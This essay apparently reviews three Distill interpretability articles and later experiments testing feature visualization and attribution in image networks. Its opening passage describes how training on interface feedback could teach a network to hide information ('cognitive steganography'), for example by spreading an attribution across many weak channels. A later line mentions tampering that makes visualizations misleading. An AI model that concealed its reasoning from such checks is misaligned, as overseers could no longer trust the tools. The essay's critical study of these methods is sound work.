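*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives its most far-reaching warning in a parenthesis. The article suggests that people could give feedback on how a network reaches its decisions as well as on the decisions themselves. The network could be trained on that feedback because gradients can pass through nearly all the article's techniques. This could help address bias that may be too subtle for people to notice in the network's outputs, or that may not appear there during training. The parenthesis warns that such training would optimize the network to look right in the interface, so the network might end up misleading its users. A footnote connects this risk with "cognitive steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding information in something that looks innocent.

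The dumbbells with arms attached can illustrate this, though the article doesn't work through an example. Suppose an arm detector adds 2 to the "dumbbell" logit, and the trainers penalize that attribution until it reaches zero. The network may now recognize dumbbells without relying on arms. It may also have spread the same information over 20 channels that add 0.1 each. The total is still 2, but an interface that lists only the strongest channels would show none of them. The penalty is equally low in both cases, so it doesn't push training towards the first. Looking at the interface again wouldn't distinguish them either, so the trainers would have to test the network on photographs of dumbbells without arms and of arms without dumbbells.

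### The list at the end of the atlas article

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* ends with "Technical Notes and Limitations", the most specific list of limits in the three articles. The list begins with the need to sample enough images from the same distribution as the ones we want to know about. The authors sampled training photographs because they wanted to see what the network had learned to recognize. They generally used a million activations but found that 100,000 were often sufficient.

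The difference can matter for rare patterns. If a pattern accounts for one activation in 50,000, we expect 20 examples in a million but only two in 100,000, and a sample of 100,000 has about a 14% chance of containing none. A gap in an atlas is therefore ambiguous. If there is no region for violins, the sample may lack violins or the network may not distinguish them from other things. The article also suggests that the dependence on data could be useful, since someone could run an unfamiliar dataset through the network to get an overview of what the dataset contains.

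The next limit on the list is that an atlas loses the compositional structure of the activations. Activation Atlas describes an activation vector as a mixture of a couple of hundred neurons. Even if each of 200 neurons could only be on or off, there would be about 10^60 combinations, and the atlas samples only a million activations. The icon for a beach doesn't show which neurons produce the sand and which the water, so it doesn't help a reader predict what sand with fur would look like. In the article's alphabet analogy, an atlas shows common words without their spelling. The article offers the 2017 figure that adds neurons as a partial remedy. It also reports a vague suspicion that matrix factorization could help, though how is unclear.

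The maps of different layers are also not aligned, and similar features appear in random places on each map. This caveat applies to the "peninsulas" that readers saw forming from mixed4a to mixed4e, but it comes much later and doesn't mention them. The conclusion adds that it is hard to learn anything by comparing atlases of two slightly different models. Partly for this reason, Activation Atlas calls atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve their networks.

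An atlas takes between several minutes and several hours to make. The result can also depend on the settings, and the natural check, remaking the atlas with different ones, takes that long each time. UMAP and t-SNE are both reasonable choices but could give different maps. A finer grid can also separate activations that a coarse one averages together. Some of the later figures tie the grid size to the zoom level, so a reader can test an icon by zooming in to see whether it still appears in the smaller cells.

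The last item applies to every atlas in the article, because the average over a grid cell may not be close to any activation that the network really produces. A clustering algorithm such as k-means groups the activations directly in the original space, so the centre of each group is close to real activations. Activation Atlas reports that k-means and two other clustering methods gave subjectively worse and less interpretable pictures. It keeps the grid for that reason, and because the grid lets readers zoom while everything stays in place.

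Activation Atlas uses a grid rather than clustering, which arguably represents the activations better, partly because the pictures made from clusters were harder to read. The optimization may just have worked less well on the cluster centres. But if typical activations do give muddled pictures, the grid makes the layer look tidier than it is. Measuring the distance from each cell's average to the nearest real activation would show how many icons represent something the network rarely produces.

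### The published reviews

All three reviewers of *Feature Visualization* are anonymous. Qiqi Yan, Guillaume Alain and an anonymous reviewer assessed *Building Blocks* (2018), and David Bau and two anonymous reviewers assessed *Activation Atlas* (2019). Bau was well suited to the task because he had led the study that found single neurons easier to interpret than random directions.

Distill kept the review discussion as well as the decision. For another of its articles, Ecosyste.ms lists separate public GitHub issues for a review, the authors' response and the editorial decision. Activation Atlas thanks its reviewers for improving it significantly. None of the three articles marks which caveats a reviewer asked for, so a reader can't tell from the published text whether the authors volunteered the long list of caveats in the 2019 article or added it under pressure.

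### Warnings a learner can act on

Some of these caveats are easy to turn into exercises. A learner who knows that the authors hand-picked the random directions can draw ten at random and look at all of them. A learner who knows that an atlas depends on its grid can zoom in. "Speculative" and "almost no clue" are honest descriptions of the state of the field, but they apply equally to every figure, so they don't help anyone tell a sound figure from a misleading one.

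The articles also never estimate what share of GoogLeNet's neurons are clear, mixed or unreadable, which a newcomer would need to know. A learner can get a rough figure by choosing 50 channels at random from the appendix to *Feature Visualization* and sorting their pictures into those three groups. If 30 look clear, the share of clear ones is probably between 46% and 74%. This would measure only how readable the pictures are, since a clear picture can still give the wrong idea of its neuron.

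The articles barely discuss other architectures. Feature Visualization (2017) doesn't address whether its recipe works on other networks, which would have been useful to know because it later worked poorly on vision transformers. Building Blocks (2018) provides code for trying other networks, and Activation Atlas (2019) states only that its patches were tested on one model.

None of the articles reports a test with readers, which is the most serious omission. The successful guess about the baseball came from the authors, who had spent months or years with such pictures. The 2018 article judges an interface by what its users conclude, so testing one requires people who didn't build it and questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

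## What later experiments found

The three articles include no tests with readers. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) soon ran one in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measuring how well the images from *Feature Visualization* help people predict what activates a channel in GoogLeNet. As far as they knew, they were the first to test this for hidden layers.

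### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

Each participant saw two photographs in the middle of a screen. One activated the chosen channel very strongly, and the other produced one of its lowest activations. Reference images on either side illustrated the two extremes, and the participant had to say which photograph belonged with the strongly activating references. Some trials used optimized images as references, some used real photographs, and some had no references.

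In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs than with optimized images and, when correct, about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised by the result.

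Suppose a participant either knows the answer or guesses. Someone who knows it in 64% of trials guesses in the other 36% and gets half of those right, for a score of 82%. A score of 92% requires knowing the answer in 84% of trials. On this simple model, photographs reduced the share of trials in which people guessed from 36% to 16%.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, accuracy was 72% for optimized images and 91% for photographs. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy was 65% and 73%, respectively. With the full set of references, photographs led by 10 points in the first experiment and 19 in the second, so we can be more certain of the direction of the difference than of its size.

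With a single reference, people scored 65%, which by the same simple model means that they knew the answer in only 30% of trials. This result matters most for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, because a semantic dictionary has one picture for each channel. It applies less directly to an atlas, whose icons represent averaged activations rather than channels.

Participants who already knew about convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues also compared random channels with hand-picked ones, most of which came from the channels that *Feature Visualization* presents as easy to interpret. Accuracy was slightly higher for the hand-picked channels, but the difference wasn't significant, though an experiment with ten people could miss a modest difference. The result is still no evidence that the article's choice of channels made the method look much better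 than it is. It also suggests that a clear-looking picture doesn't make a channel much easier to predict, which is a problem for a learner who sorts channels by the clarity of their pictures.

Participants disagreed about how intuitive the optimized images were. Their ratings averaged to neutral, and a few found the images exhausting. The researchers write that they were often surprised when a participant chose correctly.

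One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, because the two images in the question were photographs too. Suppose the channel whose top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball responds only to the ball. A participant could answer correctly by matching the dog in the question to the dogs in the references, without knowing that the ball matters. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to explain how networks behave on natural images, and that their experiment tested this. That is a good reason to use photographs for prediction, but it doesn't show whether participants understood what the channel responds to.

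The researchers also chose photographs from the far ends of each channel's range to get the best possible performance. The 82% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what readers would achieve with ordinary photographs. Both experiments used one network and one visualization method.

### Covering part of a photograph

If optimized images separate the causes of an activation from things that merely occur alongside them, they should help people predict what happens when part of a photograph disappears. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021, again on GoogLeNet channels. They built each question as follows:

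1. Take a photograph that strongly activates the channel.
2. Try a square of 90 by 90 pixels at every position, filled with the average colour of the pixels it covers.
3. Keep two copies, one with the square where it leaves the activation highest and one with the square where it leaves the activation lowest.
4. Ask which copy activates the channel more.

The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they analysed the answers of 50 people for each type of reference. Each person saw only one type and answered 18 scored questions. Two of the researchers also answered the questions for every type.

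| Reference images | Accuracy of the online participants |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimized images | 67% |
| Nine strongly activating photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four optimized images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Two simple rules that ignore the channel scored 63%: choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, and choosing the copy in which the square covers the more uniform area. People shown optimized images scored about four points higher than they could have by following such a rule.

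This is evidence against the large advantage for optimized images that the argument in *Feature Visualization* would lead us to expect. *Feature Visualization* presented separating causes from correlations as a strength of the method, so none of its caveats prepared readers for this result.

The test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a smaller advantage, though. The blurred photographs clearly marked the important patch, yet they helped no more than the ordinary ones. The two researchers who had designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. If neither strong hints nor expertise raises scores much, other types of image may not be able to raise them much either. The square also covers about a sixth of an image 224 pixels wide. It would often hide a dog's eyes and snout together, so the test couldn't measure the benefit of a picture that correctly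 showed only the eyes. Zimmermann and colleagues mention the square's fixed size and shape as a limitation.

Accuracy was at or just above chance for most channels but high for a few, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. People tended to do better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the channel.

Fel and colleagues later used the same task in their MACO study. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes that test, suggests a parallel study using meaningful directions in activation space instead of single neurons. That would come closer to testing the icons in an atlas.

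### Nine networks and harder questions

Borowski and colleagues had tested only GoogLeNet, so their result might not have held for other networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with two whole photographs on nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, while others had first trained on 400 million images from the web. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

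With photographs as references, people got about 80% right for every network. Most differences between the networks weren't significant, and none reached the 10 points that the researchers considered relevant in practice. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored lower. One reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret was that they have more neurons and so should have less need for superposition.

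Photographs helped more than optimized images for every network on which the researchers tested both. They left out optimized images for the vision transformers because the usual method produced incoherent pictures. They also rejected a published alternative after finding that it worked largely by adding random noise until something activated the unit.

Optimized images helped significantly more for a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary ResNet50. This fits the suggestion in *Feature Visualization* that the noise in optimized images is related to adversarial examples. Among the other networks, optimized images helped about as much only for GoogLeNet. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for the adversarially trained ResNet50.

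The researchers then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet50 and one trained on captioned web images. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which still activate the unit more strongly than about 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs and almost to chance when they were optimized images.

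*Feature Visualization* warned that optimization produces extreme examples and that photographs can show a wider range of responses. But it gave readers little reason to expect that the optimized images might become almost useless so close to the extreme. The reference photographs, which were also extreme, lost much of their value too. The practical lesson is to include photographs with moderate activations, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports doing in its own check of neurons.

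Asking about moderate activations might be unfair if a unit responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. That makes the objection less likely to hold but doesn't rule it out, since two kinds of image can produce overlapping ranges of activation.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy with optimized images. Confident answers were more often correct for two networks at most, compared with almost all the networks when the references were photographs. A reader who feels sure what an optimized image means therefore has less reason to trust that feeling than one who has looked at photographs.

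The 2023 experiment also bears on the warning in *Feature Visualization* that settings make fair comparisons hard. The researchers found that the number of steps and the weight of the diversity term, which earlier studies had tuned for GoogLeNet, didn't transfer well to other networks. The best values could differ even between two units in the same layer. For each unit, they therefore used the largest diversity weight they could find at which its optimized images still activated it at least as strongly as any photograph did. Someone who copies the 2017 settings to a new network and gets poor pictures can't tell whether the network or the settings caused them.

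### A program in place of the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units this way would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel avoided that cost in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) by having a program answer the questions. The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

Suppose photograph A has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating references and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, a difference of 0.3. Photograph B has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5, a difference of −0.1. The program chooses A, because its difference is 0.4 higher, and converts that gap into a probability of being right. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 such questions.

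The scores agreed closely with the human results from 2023. The correlation was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units, where noise in the human answers would have limited even a perfect method to about 0.82. For a stronger test, the researchers used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in GoogLeNet and in ResNet50 before any person had seen them. A new group of 236 participants did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

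They then scored over 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. GoogLeNet came first. In 2018 *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had warned readers that GoogLeNet's neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and the ranking supports this. However, the network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, so the networks differ less than the ranking might suggest. Much of the difference came from the lowest-scoring units. Some networks had a large group of units with scores just above 0.5, which means the program could do little better than guess.

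Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. When the researchers trained a ResNet50, its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images and then fell as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

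A unit can score highly without being informative. Even before training, ResNet50 scored well above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A unit that responds to anything blue is easy to match with blue photographs, but we learn little from it about how the network recognizes a fireboat. The score measures how similar a unit's extreme photographs look, so we still have to find out what the unit does for the network.

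Zimmermann and colleagues also compared the units of a layer with features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference in their scores. This exploratory comparison doesn't support the hope that autoencoder features will look clearer. It also doesn't contradict the warning in *Feature Visualization* that neurons might be the wrong units to study, because a feature can be closer to what the network uses even if the photographs that activate it are no more alike.

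Researchers studying newer visualization methods have often asked different questions. People gave good ratings to images from VITAL and EnergyDPS, but those ratings don't show whether someone who sees the images can predict how a unit responds to a new photograph. Görgün and colleagues report that every method they compared, including VITAL, had difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

### Does the network process the images like photographs?

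An optimized image might look like a cat to us but affect the network quite differently from a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this by comparing activations inside GoogLeNet. They used the class outputs at the end of the network because the right answer for these is known; for example, the output for a cat class should respond to cats.

For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and an optimized image with a photograph of its class. The measure was Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest. They then rescaled the results:

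score = (s_optimized − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Suppose two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.5 in some layer, a cat photograph and a pizza photograph have 0.2, and an optimized cat image and a cat photograph have 0.23. The score is (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the optimized image resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than a pizza photograph does.

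The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and increased only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some difference in the early layers is unsurprising, because an optimized image can have unusual colours and textures and still contain a recognizable cat. The researchers were more concerned about the middle layers, which *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects. If an optimized image of a cat activates those layers no more like a photo of a cat than a photo of a pizza does, the network seems to identify the two cats through different computations.

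Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That goes further than their experiment, which covers class outputs in one network. A channel in mixed4a has far fewer layers between it and the pixels, so there may be less opportunity for the network to process its optimized image differently from photographs. Backgrounds could also account for part of the difference. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble one another partly because of the sky, so an optimized aeroplane without any sky would score lower even if it showed exactly the aeroplane features the network responds to.

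The check is most useful for comparing methods of the same kind. Passing it doesn't prove that a method is reliable, as the researchers note. Passing would be especially weak evidence that VITAL is reliable, because it makes an image's activations match those of real photographs and should therefore score well.

None of the articles warned readers about this difference in processing. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* asks whether a neuron's picture shows its meaning accurately, but its check was to look at images, and it reports no comparison of the activations those images produced in earlier layers.

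### What the highest and lowest activations leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what we could learn from a perfect visualization. If we knew the images that activate a unit most and least, and its activation for each, could we predict its activation for any other image?

If an activation ranges from 0 to 1, guessing the midpoint, 0.5, is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no way of using the two images that produce the lowest and highest activations can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for functions that only ever increase.

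An example with a single input shows why. Let the input x run from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

- The first rises slowly from 0 to 0.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, and then quickly to 1.
- The second rises quickly from 0 to 0.9 as x goes from 0 to 0.1, and then slowly to 1.

Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at x = 0.5, the first has an activation of about 0.06 and the second about 0.94. Any prediction based only on the visualizations must therefore be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of them, and sharper bends can bring this minimum error arbitrarily close to 0.5.

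If we knew that the unit's activation was linear, its values at the two extremes would determine every value between them, and the activation at 0.5 would have to be 0.5. This works only with one input. The edge detector from the beginning has weights of +1, +1 and +1 in its right column. If we change these to +2.8, +0.1 and +0.1, the best image is still black on the left and white on the right, with a sum of 3, and the worst image and its sum of −3 also stay the same. But when only the top right pixel is white, the original detector's sum is 1 and the new one's is 2.8. The optimized image shows which pixels should be bright and which dark, but not how much each one affects the sum.

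The theorem shows that for any unit there is another unit with the same extremes and very different behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show that training often produces such pairs, that the difference would appear on photographs, or that feature visualization is useless in practice. Participants in the first human study were right 82% of the time with optimized images, so the images clearly gave them some information in that setting.

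The theorem and the human studies are compatible, because people make assumptions that the theorem doesn't allow. Someone who matches a photograph to a reference assumes that images that look alike activate the unit about equally. Geirhos and colleagues found that if you know a strict enough limit on how fast a function can change, you can tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For real units, the assumption seems to hold well enough at the extremes, but the drop to near chance at the 99th percentile suggests that it stops being much help a short way from them.

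Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its feature visualizations misleading while barely affecting how it classifies photographs. They still consider the method useful for exploration, but they advise against using it to confirm anything and recommend combining it with other methods, including dataset examples. Carter and colleagues followed their exploration with a separate test using the baseball, but readers who stop at the icon have explored without testing what they saw.

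### Testing attribution

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warned that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable. More evidence came later in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. In their main test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether its saliency maps changed. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the network has learned. According to Geirhos and colleagues, many existing saliency methods failed simple checks like these.

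Those checks concern heatmaps over pixels, so they don't directly test the article's attribution from one hidden layer to another or to the logits. The same idea carries over easily, though. Suppose we keep GoogLeNet up to mixed4d as it is and randomize everything after it. Activation times gradient should change, because the gradient depends on the later weights. But the change can be hard to see. Take three channels with activations of 10, 4 and 0:

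| Channel | Activation | Trained gradient | Attribution | Random gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long fur | 10 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Floppy ear | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Wheel | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the later layers have random weights, the attribution still goes to fur and ears, and none goes to wheels. The signs have reversed, but a viewer who looked only at which channels stand out might still find this convincing. The heatmap in the channel interface wouldn't change, because it shows only activations in mixed4d.

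Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), proved a result similar to the one Geirhos and colleagues proved about visualizations. It covers methods that, like integrated gradients, satisfy completeness and add up attributions when models are added together. If the model can be complicated enough, using such a method to infer how it responds to a changed input may work no better than random guessing.

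Suppose a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 and we measure attribution from a baseline of 0. In one network, the Labrador logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation and reaches 2. In another, it rises by 1 per unit until the activation is 3, then falls by 1 per unit, so it also ends at 2. Integrated gradients gives the channel an attribution of 2 in both networks, but a slightly higher activation would raise the logit in the first network and lower it in the second.

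The theorem doesn't cover activation times gradient, which generally lacks completeness. In this example, the method gives 4 × 0.5 = 2 for the first network and 4 × (−1) = −4 for the second. The minus sign correctly shows that a slightly floppier ear would lower the second logit. But removing the ear would also lower that logit, by 2, while a reader would take −4 to mean that removing it would raise the logit by 4.

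Neither problem arises when the relationship is exactly linear. Both should be less serious between neighbouring blocks than across several blocks, as in the opening figure of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

Attribution between hidden layers can still be informative. Görgün and colleagues traced an ear-detecting neuron in ResNet50 back to an earlier block using layer-wise relevance propagation, a different attribution method. One earlier channel was active on the ears and another on the background, and the method marked only the ears as relevant. This is one illustration rather than a test, but it shows a distinction that a map of activations would miss.

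A reader can check an attribution in a particular network without a theorem. To test whether the floppy-ear channel adds 2 to the Labrador logit, the reader can set the channel to zero, rerun the later layers and see how far the logit falls. Testing every channel in a block like mixed4d takes about 500 of these short runs per photograph.
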